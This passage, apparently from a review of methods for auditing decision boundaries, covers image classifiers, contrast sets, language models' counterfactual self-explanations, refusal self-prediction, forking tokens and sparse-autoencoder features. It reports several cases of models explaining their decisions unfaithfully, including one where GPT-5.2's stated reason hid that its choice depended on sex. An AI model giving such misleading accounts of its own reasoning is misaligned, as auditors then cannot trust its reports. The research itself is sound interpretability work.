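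The result of 16 against 11 is weaker evidence for intervention than it looks, because an observational method also identified all 16. That method predicts a classifier's logit on real images from their concept scores and colour, then picks the concept with the largest weight. Rahman and colleagues point out that matching had removed most of the correlations that mislead such methods, so these controls couldn't expose the methods' main weakness. The two approaches disagreed on the six main melanoma classifiers, which learned from images where concepts occur together. The observational method gave vascular structures the largest weight in all six, but in the audit the vascular sweep raised the logit by only 0.29 on average, compared with 2.77 for pigmentation.

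In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) report a clearer advantage for intervention. Their method finds the part of an image that shows a concept, hides it and measures how much the probability of a class changes. On photographs of faces, its results correlated with reference effects at 0.42 to 0.62 across three networks, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. On pictures of objects and scenes, the correlations were 0.26 to 0.34 for their method and 0.03 to 0.12 for TCAV. But the reference effects also came from hiding parts of images, which favours a method that does the same. Their method also can't test a concept that has no location in the image, such as lighting.

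### Shuffled labels and leaking knobs

An audit also has to come out negative when there is nothing to find. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on melanoma labels that they had shuffled at random. Its largest response to any knob was 0.09 logits, compared with a typical value of about 4 for the melanoma classifiers. This is less reassuring than it looks, because its logits also hardly varied from one image to another. Relative to that variation, its response was almost half as large as that of the melanoma classifiers.

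They trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels, bringing the total to 18, and 13% of the tests on these classifiers gave a significant positive effect. Four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors under the rule for matched controls, and one as a pigment-network detector.

This happens because the significance test checks only whether one network responds consistently across many generated images. A network trained on meaningless labels still computes a fixed function of the image, and a sweep that darkens the lesion may shift its output in the same direction nearly every time. Generating more images would make such an effect more statistically significant.

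A better comparison is with the shuffled classifiers. For each control, Rahman and colleagues took the effect of the target knob, subtracted the largest effect of any other knob, and divided by the variation in the classifier's logits. The resulting margin was larger than that of every shuffled classifier for all eight pigment-network controls, all eight vascular controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls. The regression controls had margins near zero, so the audit's success on them is much less convincing. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the earlier results, so it needs a fresh test.

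The response to the pigmentation sweep is fairly robust. It was positive in all 15 melanoma classifiers trained on the original data (averaging 3.12 logits) and in all six trained on a second dataset (averaging 4.01). Relative to the variation in each classifier's logits, the response of the six main classifiers was about four times the average for shuffled classifiers.

It's less certain that the classifiers respond to pigmentation itself. On realistic starting values, the pigmentation knob raised measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and measured veil by 7.2. It counted as a working pigmentation knob because no other knob raised pigmentation more. Rahman and colleagues estimated that the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the sweep's effect on the six main classifiers. In 31 sweeps where pigmentation rose more than any other concept, the logit still rose in all six classifiers.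 The veil is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the changes they could measure explained at most 29% of the variation in the logit changes.

Leakage can also hide an effect. The vascular knob lowered other concepts too, which seems to have cancelled part of the classifiers' response to blood vessels. That may explain some of the disagreement with the observational method.

### What a direct comparison would need

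Rahman and colleagues mainly measure how much the logit changes over a whole sweep, not whether the image crosses the decision boundary. A rise of 3.12 flips the decision if the logit starts at −1 but not if it starts at −6, and they count both equally. Their results therefore bear more directly on intervention versus association than on borderline versus clear inputs. DeGrave and colleagues and Xing and colleagues studied changes that crossed the boundary, but they didn't compare borderline starting images with clear ones.

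Such a comparison could use the matched controls, with shuffled classifiers to measure false alarms. For each classifier, a researcher would choose borderline and clear starting images with similar concept values and apply the same edits to both. The values should be similar because a borderline image for a pigmentation detector will often have middling pigmentation, which leaves a different amount of room for change than a clear image does. The researcher would then count how many images of each kind are needed to identify the target.

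The test should score labels, probabilities and logits separately. The loan model suggests that borderline images will have a large advantage when the auditor sees only labels, but little or none when the auditor sees logits, unless the logits have saturated. The test should also include classifiers that require two concepts together and classifiers that accept either one, because a borderline pair may not reveal a condition that editing a clear case would. Running the same comparison on unedited images would separate the benefit of being near the boundary from the benefit of editing.

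A first attempt could reuse the sweeps from Rahman and colleagues, who have already recorded a logit for every image. Someone could sort the sweeps by starting logit, keep only the labels, and see whether the sweeps that start near the boundary identify the targets with fewer images.

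## Where are a language model's boundaries, and can it report them?

An auditor can change a photograph gradually until an image classifier's label flips, but can change a prompt only in discrete steps. For example, no sentence lies halfway between "the applicant has a degree" and "the applicant has no degree". There may therefore be no prompt at which two answers tie exactly. In practice, a borderline input is either one of two similar prompts that get different answers, or a single prompt that gets different answers when sampled repeatedly.

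The distance between two prompts is also hard to define. Adding the word "not" reverses a text's meaning while barely changing its wording, and a paraphrase can change every word without changing the meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a local decision boundary as all the inputs within some distance of a starting input, together with their labels. This works for text because it doesn't need a smooth space, but someone still has to choose the distance.

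### Ties between whole replies

Liang and colleagues measure how close a prompt is to a tie between its two most probable replies by squaring the difference between the replies' log-probabilities. They call the result the decision potential, and its values over all prompts form the Decision Potential Surface. The potential is 0 at the boundary. If the top reply has a probability of 40%, the potential is about 0.5 when the next reply has 20% and about 21 when it has 0.4%. Like the gap between logits, the potential measures a difference between scores, not a distance between prompts.

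Nobody can check every possible reply, so Liang and colleagues sample K replies and use the two most probable of them. The result is exact if the sample contains the true top two. By their formula, if each of those has a probability of 1%, about 370 samples will include both at least 95% of the time. Even the most probable wording of a long reply may have a probability of one in a million, and the same guarantee then takes about 3.7 million samples. For long replies, they suggest measuring the potential one token at a time, given the text so far.

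The researchers tested the approximation against an estimate from 20,000 samples. With 10,000 samples, the error in the potential was below 64 with 90% confidence. They don't consider this large, because the potential is a square. But for a prompt exactly at the boundary, an estimate of 64 would make the top reply seem about 3,000 times as probable as the next. The method therefore seems too coarse to locate a boundary for replies like these.

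Liang and colleagues also compared models on harmful requests before and after alignment training. The surface was lower and flatter after training, which they interpret as broad regions that favour refusal. The surface can't establish this, because a low potential means only that two replies are about equally probable. They could be a refusal and a full answer, or two wordings of the same refusal. An auditor cares only about the first case, so it is usually more useful to group sampled replies by meaning and compare the groups' shares.

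### Maps of small input spaces

If the input has only two features, a researcher can map the boundary by asking the model to label every point on a grid. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, did this for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave each model 128 labeled points from two classes that a straight line could separate, then asked it to label each point on a 50-by-50 grid.

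All the models produced fragmented maps, with patches of one label inside the other label's area. The models included GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. More examples improved accuracy but didn't remove the patches, so a model could score well on a test and still have a ragged boundary. The boundary also moved when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the examples, renamed the labels or stored the model's weights at lower precision. Lower precision mostly flipped answers where the model's confidence was near 50%. Further training on 1,000 other classification tasks made the boundary smoother, as long as it changed the model's earlier layers and not just the last one.

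An auditor who searches for a boundary by bisection may end up at the edge of a small patch. The features that differ across that edge are weak evidence of the model's general rule.

Newer models have produced tidier maps, though on different tasks. In *how does a blind model see the earth*, a blogger gives models the coordinates of points around the world and asks whether each is "Land" or "Water". The blogger colours each point by the relative probability of the two words, or by four repeated answers if the model's probabilities are unavailable (Willison, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced one of the better maps.

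Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, mapped how Llama 3.3 70B predicts a person's income from age and education. When they repeated the mapping with 50 wordings of the prompt, the predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary. These maps don't show that newer models would draw a clean line from 128 examples, because a model has learned about geography and incomes in training, while the points in the 2024 study were bare numbers.

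### Contrast sets

A grid is impractical for ordinary text. Gardner and colleagues instead asked experts to make small changes to test examples so that the correct answer changed. For example, one sentence described an astronaut's career "once she was picked" by NASA, and changing "once" to "before" reversed the order of events. The experts didn't look at any model's answers, so that their edits wouldn't depend on one model's quirks. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. This differs from an adversarial example, which changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

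Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. A film review classifier was right on 93.8% of the original examples and 84.2% of the edited ones. On a reading test that required arithmetic, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain these drops. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, they did at most 3 points worse on the edited examples in three of them and about 7 points worse in the fourth.

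The most revealing case was a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the words from "with" onward describe the talks. If the sentence instead ends "with great urgency", that phrase describes the demanding. The parser got both the original and the edited sentence right in only 17% of such pairs. Gardner and colleagues infer that it mostly used the words up to "with" and not the words after it. The meaning of the phrase is a concept that should have changed the parser's output, but it usually didn't.

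Contrast sets test whether a model's boundary agrees with the correct one near a given example, but they don't show where the model's boundary is. As Gardner and colleagues point out, they can reveal a mismatch, but confirming a match would require labeling every nearby input, which nobody can do. They also don't always isolate a concept. To turn one negative film review into a positive one, the experts changed several phrases at once, so a change in the model's answer wouldn't show which phrase mattered.

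### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

An audit would take much less work if a model could report where its boundary is. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to predict a low risk. The model's answer is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

Mayne and colleagues tested such explanations on three tasks small enough to list every possible input. The income task asks whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations). The second task gives a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and asks whether it cost more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations). The third gives a person's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and asks whether they have heart disease (1,936 combinations). By collecting a model's answer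 to every combination, they obtained its whole decision boundary. They could then find, for any input, the nearest one with the opposite answer.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model classified an input, then tried to edit it so that its answer would change. The researchers showed the edited input to the same model in a new conversation and called the edit valid if the answer flipped. They also measured how much larger the edit was than the smallest one that would have flipped the answer. To measure an edit's size, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaged the results across all features. For example, adding one bedroom on a scale from 1 to 5 is a change of a quarter of the range, so if there are four features and the other three stay the same, the distance is 1/16.

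When the models were free to make any edit, the answer nearly always flipped, but the edits went far past the boundary. o3's edits flipped the answer every time, and overshot by an average of 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease, where the largest possible distance is 1. To get a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. Edits this large don't show which feature mattered or where the threshold was.

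When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models' edits were usually too small. On the income task, the average share of valid edits fell from 97% to 36%. The valid edits from o3 now overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02, but these figures overstate its accuracy because they exclude failed edits, and a tiny edit is most likely to work when the input is already near the boundary. On average, the models found a nearest opposite input 15% of the time, compared with 3% when they could make any edit. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

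This trade-off persisted under three other measures of distance and 20 rewordings of each request. An unstable boundary doesn't seem to cause the failures, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income task failed on all 50 reworded maps. Trouble calculating distances doesn't explain the failures either, at least for the stronger models, because o3 always picked the closest of four inputs in a separate test, yet its edits usually failed.

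Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models don't try to predict their own answers. They read 30 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found that it compared the sizes of possible edits but wrote as if another model would make the decision. When they told it to predict its own answer to each candidate, the share of valid edits rose only from 21% to 23%. They suggest this is because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

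The tasks had only two to four features, and models might do worse on richer inputs. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on ordinary text and found that results varied greatly with the task. Each model had to edit texts so that its own answers would change to a stated target. The edits achieved this for 42% to 99% of film reviews, depending on the model, but for only 0% to 13% of school mathematics problems. The mathematics test was stricter because the model had to reach one particular number, not just a different one. In one case, a Llama model had to revise a problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed a weight from 2 pounds to 3, which made the correct answer 22, and then answered 26.

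When asked to edit mathematics problems so that its answer would be a target number, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters never gave that number in a new conversation. It gave the number 86% of the time when the original answer and the request for an edit were still in the conversation. This is the study's most useful result for auditors, because a check in the same conversation may confirm an edit that doesn't work anywhere else.

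### Do larger and newer models explain themselves better?

Larger models seem to be better at making edits that flip their own answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that flipped the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made a greater share of their changes to words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

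When models were asked to identify their reasons before making the edit, their edits became smaller and matched the human annotations better, but tended to flip the answer less often. Someone who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text but didn't know the smallest edit that would have worked, so their results don't show that larger models escape the trade-off.

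The best evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, for instance about a patient's heart disease, and explained its answer in ordinary words. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features. This tests simulatability, with models in place of people. Seeing the explanation removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on which model wrote it.

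These results are compatible with the earlier failures. An explanation can help with predictions about other patients by correctly reporting that a patient's age raised the predicted risk, even if it doesn't give the age at which the answer would flip.

The explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predicting models gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and the reason in its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation did not mention sex, which was the only difference between the two versions and which an auditor would want to know about.

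It's less clear whether models have any special knowledge of themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations removed more errors than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in a different test, which trained two small models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. After training on the same records, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. Larger models may differ, but even the first study found only a small advantage. An auditor shouldn't assume that the model under examination is the best source of information about its own decisions.

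### Can models predict their own refusals?

Predicting a refusal is easier than finding a minimal edit, because the model only has to answer yes or no. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model read a request and predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and each came in three wordings.

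Overall, the predictions were right 80% of the time for Llama and 89% to 96% of the time for the other models. Gondil then looked at boundary cases, which he defined as requests the model refused 20% to 40% or 60% to 80% of the time, regardless of how harmful they seemed.

Gondil used d′ (d-prime), a statistic from signal detection theory, to measure how well each model's predictions distinguished its future refusals from its future answers. It compares how often the model predicted a refusal when it later refused with how often it predicted one when it later answered. Each rate is converted to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and d′ is the first position minus the second. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, and one with rates of 90% and 10% has a d′ of about 2.6.

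Across all requests, d′ was between 2.4 and 3.5. It was 40% to 75% lower for boundary cases than for clear ones. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 1.78 for requests the model almost always answered to 0.51 for those it usually answered, which corresponds, for example, to predicting a refusal for 60% of the requests it refused and 40% of those it answered.

Some of this fall in accuracy follows from the definition. If a model refuses one of three wordings and makes the same prediction for all three, it can be right at most two times out of three. GPT-5.2 was right 66% of the time on the requests it usually answered, which is about that limit. The two Claude models were right 75% and 78% of the time, so they must have predicted some of the differences between wordings. Gondil notes that variable behaviour is harder to predict. The fall is therefore weak evidence that models know less about themselves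 near the boundary, but their predictions are still least useful there.

Gondil also reports that each model refused at most one request 40% to 60% of the time, and infers that models are rarely near an even split between refusing and answering. The design can't support this inference, because with three responses to a request, the refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A rate between 40% and 60% is impossible unless some requests had a different number of responses. If a model refuses each wording with a probability of 50%, the request has a 75% chance of counting as a boundary case and a 25% chance of looking like a clear one. Larsen sampled each request 20 times and found one that a model refused exactly half the time.

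A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably reveal its errors. Gondil asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came with the highest rating. When they gave that rating, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 98% of the time and Llama only 76%. An auditor can use such ratings to decide which requests to check first, but only after comparing them with the model's behaviour.

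### What the auditor has to measure

A model's account of its own boundary is a reasonable source of hypotheses. If a model reports that lower blood pressure would have changed its prediction, the auditor can test whether blood pressure matters and in which direction. The auditor shouldn't rely on any threshold in the account or conclude that a feature is irrelevant because the account omits it.

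To run the test, the auditor makes the change, shows the model the new prompt in a fresh conversation and observes its response. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers let models run this test themselves by sending the altered prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. They did this because models mostly fail to estimate what they would have decided under different circumstances.

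One run per input isn't enough, because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted how often a behaviour occurred in 30 responses before and after each edit. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after an edit renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names caused the error, although they don't affect what the function does. An AI agent ran the whole investigation, and a typical investigation cost a dollar or two.

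With 30 responses to each prompt, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues allowed for this by counting an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if the change was 15 points or less. An auditor who wants to detect smaller effects needs more responses per prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues filtered out behaviours that changed with the wording for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character being Sarah in one version and Anna in another. Near a boundary, even an irrelevant edit can flip the answer. To find out whether a concept caused the flip, the auditor should compare the edit's effect with that of irrelevant edits of a similar size, and then change the same concept in other prompts.

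## What do uncertain tokens and borderline activations show?

A prompt can change only in discrete steps, but a language model's activations are numbers that a researcher with access to the model can change gradually to look for a decision boundary between two prompts. Researchers also look for boundaries in the text a model writes, at tokens where a different choice would have led to a different answer.

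### Stable regions

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's vector after the first layer for each of two prompts, A for the first prompt and B for the second. They replaced A with the blend A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the activity after the last layer had moved from its value for the first prompt.

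One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", which a small Qwen2 model continues with "quiet", and the same text with "in" instead of "very", which it continues with "a". As α rose, the output stayed almost constant, changed sharply, then stayed almost constant again. The difference between the logits of the two predicted words followed a similar curve, so the jump was a change in the model's prediction. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output hardly changes stable regions. They are a form of saturation, so a small push inside one may have no effect even if the model uses the concept being tested.

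The jump develops during training. Janiak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly even rate along the path. The change became more abrupt as training progressed and was more abrupt in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. These excerpts are a less direct test than the sentences about the house. The researchers replaced only the last token's vector, so the model still read the rest of the first excerpt, and its output need not match the second excerpt's even at α = 1.

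Stable regions also seem to be large. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switched sign, but the output jumped only about once.

The link between these regions and meaning is weak. For three pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly, with no jump. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a region, and report that a larger analysis supports this. But the main comparison uses only six pairs, and the contrast was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. The general pattern appeared in several other model families but not in Gemma.

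The regions may instead separate prompts that need different next words, whether or not their meanings differ much. One "dissimilar" pair differs only in whether someone phones "her" or "him", and the model continues "her" with "mom" and "him" with a full stop. In one "similar" pair, students flip through pages "of" or pages "in". A blend may also be unlike anything real text produces, so the jump doesn't show how the model treats a real borderline prompt.

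### Forking tokens

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) studies decisions that happen while a model is writing. It calls a token a forking token if replacing it with another probable token leads to a very different outcome. To find such tokens, the researchers first have the model write an answer, taking the most probable token each time. At each position in that answer, they take up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, force the model to use each one, and sample 30 continuations for each. A second model extracts the final answers. The researchers weight these answers by the tokens' probabilities to get a distribution of final answers for each position, then use a statistical test to look for positions where the distribution changes abruptly.

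They applied this to GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They also estimated how likely the model was to finish an answer without choosing an alternative token that greatly shifts the distribution.

| Task | What the model has to do | Answers with an abrupt change | Chance of no major shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Answer yes or no about a series of coin flips | 0% | 20% |
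| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8k | Solve mathematics problems without answer choices | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions by combining several facts | 32% | 26% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 27% |

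The two measures can differ widely, as they do for coin flips, because the first follows the answer the model wrote, while the second also counts paths it could have taken. Both may exaggerate the shifts because Bigelow and colleagues, as they describe the method, weight each sampled continuation by its probability, even though probable continuations already appear more often in the sample. A few continuations can then dominate the estimate and make two distributions look more different than they are.

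One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before the model named an actress, its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. It then wrote "Mia", completed the name as Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and from there almost always gave the wrong answer. Its confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. An auditor who measured confidence only at the end would have mistaken this question for a clear case.

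Forks also occurred at tokens that look trivial. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by", and both answers were wrong.

### Does a fork mark a concept?

Forcing a model to use a particular token is an intervention, so a fork is good evidence that the choice of token affects the answer. But some tokens, such as a parenthesis, don't show what the choice is about, unlike the names "Mia" and "Robin".

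*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a similar case in a small Llama model. After "There are 4 friends", the model wrote a comma, and its solution left out the birthday child. When the researchers reduced the model's bias towards common tokens, it wrote "invited" and included that child. The relevant concept, whether the birthday child counts, becomes visible only in the text after the fork. The researchers present this as an illustration and didn't test whether the comma caused the error. Finding the concept behind a fork requires comparing the continuations on both sides and then testing the difference in other prompts.

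Low confidence in a token is an even weaker sign of a concept. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, note that a model is often uncertain only between variants such as "company" and "company's". But *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) found that the choice of token does affect meaning at many very uncertain positions. The experiment used diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in different orders. The researchers took the most uncertain 1% of positions and tried the five most likely tokens at each. At more than half of these positions, at least two of the tokens led to well-formed text with different meanings. This result may not hold for the other 99% of positions.

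Training also affects where forks occur. Pang and colleagues trained models to decide whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. When the models learned from human reasoning before reinforcement learning, their forking tokens were mostly relevant to the task. With reinforcement learning alone, the forking tokens tended to be general connecting words such as "but" and "because".

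Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, used likely forking points to save computation. They let a reasoning model write up to 2,048 tokens, used a confidence score to choose one position, sampled 32 continuations from there and took the majority answer. On competition mathematics and science questions, this used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than sampling 32 answers from the beginning, usually with similar accuracy. In the mathematics problems, the tokens at the chosen positions were mostly variables, digits and operators. On one set of problems, 83% of the positions were in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one.

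This is weak evidence that uncertain tokens mark important decisions. Al-Khalili and colleagues give no comparable figure for random positions, and equations make up much of a mathematical solution. Their formula may also fail to select uncertain positions, because it picks the position where the ten likeliest tokens have the lowest average log-probability. That average is −2.3 when each token has a probability of 10%, but −6.2 when one has 99.1% and the other nine have 0.1% each, so the formula picks the position where the model is almost certain. In a test with one model, choosing the position with the lowest average, the highest average or the most evenly spread probabilities gave the same 86% accuracy. The savings may come simply from sharing the first part of the answer among all 32 continuations.

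Forks can still help an auditor decide where to measure the effect of a prompt edit. On one physics question, GPT-3.5 had a 54% probability of starting its final number with "9" and a 29% probability of starting it with "8", the correct choice. The two logits differ by only 0.62, so an edit with a small effect could make "8" the more likely token. Finding forks is expensive, however, because Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens for each answer they analysed, which cost about two dollars with GPT-3.5.

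### Strong and weak activations

Researchers often interpret a neuron, a single unit of a network, by collecting its prototypes, the inputs that activate it most strongly. These examples may give a misleading picture of the neuron if weaker activations are ignored, just as a model's clearest examples of a concept may mislead if borderline inputs are ignored. But a weakly activating input isn't necessarily borderline for the model, which may still classify it with high confidence.

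Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading a neuron's strongest examples can be. In BERT, an early language model from Google, the questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

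Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in groups of ten sentences. The annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a neuron in BERT, compared with 14% of random groups. But they also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the groups that scored highest along a random direction in the network's activity, so a clear pattern is little evidence that a neuron encodes a concept. Across four collections of text, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT representing similar sentences close together, which means the most extreme sentences in a collection may share a topic simply because they are neighbours.

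Bolukbasi and colleagues found more consistent patterns when they looked at all activation levels. They divided the sentences into five levels of activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from one level to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four. Some of these patterns can't appear in the strongest examples. For instance, "quick" became steadily rarer among the Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 rose.

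Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the strongest activations matter to an image classifier. They set each neuron's activity to zero and combined the resulting changes in accuracy and loss over ImageNet's validation images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly each mattered almost nine times as much as an average image, but together they accounted for only 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. Weaker activations could also have a different meaning from the strongest ones. For example, one neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals.

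A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now use sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to describe a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set, and researchers hope that each feature represents one concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found up to 34 million features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

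Templeton and colleagues asked another Claude model to rate how well about 1,000 text examples matched the label of each of four features. Examples with weaker activations matched less well. They suggest that a weak activation could represent low confidence that a concept is present, or a related but less typical case. It could also come from interference between features, a flaw in the autoencoder or a slightly wrong label. The difference matters to an auditor because a related case helps to define the concept, while interference is only noise.

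They are not very concerned about the weakest activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. Oikarinen and Weng also found that strong activations matter more individually. We can't assume that the weak ones add up to as much in a sparse autoencoder, though, since each of its features is inactive on most inputs.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives examples of both helpful and confusing weak activations. A feature that responded strongly to nuclear weapons responded more weakly to international conflict in general, which may be a broader version of the same concept. A feature for the Space Shuttle also responded weakly to the word "shuttle" in an unrelated context and to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, perhaps because of the words themselves rather than what they referred to.

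Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared feature labels based on strongly active examples with labels based on examples from the whole activation range. A language model wrote each label after seeing 40 examples, and a second model used the label to predict whether the feature would be active in other texts. They tested each of more than 500 features on 100 inactive texts and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range. Labels based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive texts, but they missed more of the weakly active ones and were less accurate overall. A test that used only strongly active texts would not have detected these misses. Labels based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful.

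Studies still differ in which examples they use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the ten strongest sentences for each label, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The second study also tests labels on texts where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active, which is a good way to check whether a label is too broad.

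Better sampling can improve the description of what activates a feature, but it can't show that the feature affects a decision. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used labels written by GPT-4 to choose which neurons to change. On most tasks, changing these neurons had about as much effect on the model's behaviour as changing random ones. Paulo and colleagues therefore also label features by the effects of intervening on them. One feature made a model produce words associated with reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts that activated it.

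### A direction for ambiguity

An internal signal that separated ambiguous inputs from clear but difficult ones would help auditors sort low-confidence inputs. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for a signal of ambiguity by comparing 907 ambiguous sentences with clearer versions. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express worry or break bad news, and replacing "afraid" with "worried" removes the second reading. For each of four types of ambiguity, they averaged the difference in the model's activity between the two versions to get a direction.

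Nikas and colleagues then asked models whether sentences were ambiguous while pushing the models' activity forwards or backwards along these directions. In the lower-middle layers, this changed the balance between "yes" and "no" more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, but they describe the effect as weak. Pushing could also create false ambiguity, as when a model asked for the birth year of the current Dalai Lama invented a successor and described the question as slightly ambiguous.

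The directions helped a little with calibration. Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model while discouraging changes to its activity outside the ambiguity directions. On a set of questions that included ambiguous ones, its calibration error fell from 0.543 to 0.090. Most of that improvement came from fine-tuning itself, since ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.127 and the same method with random directions reduced it to 0.136.

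Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare ambiguity with uncertainty or difficulty, so the study doesn't show that the directions can separate ambiguous inputs from difficult ones. They also acknowledge that better calibration doesn't prove they found a representation of ambiguity. Many of the clearer sentences are also more explicit, as when "John and Anna are married" becomes "John and Anna are married to each other", so the directions may partly represent explicit wording. A suitable test would use easy and difficult questions, each in an ambiguous and a clear version of similar length. A direction for ambiguity should distinguish the two versions at both difficulty levels and give similar values for easy and difficult questions that are equally clear.

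## What do conflicts between values reveal about a language model?

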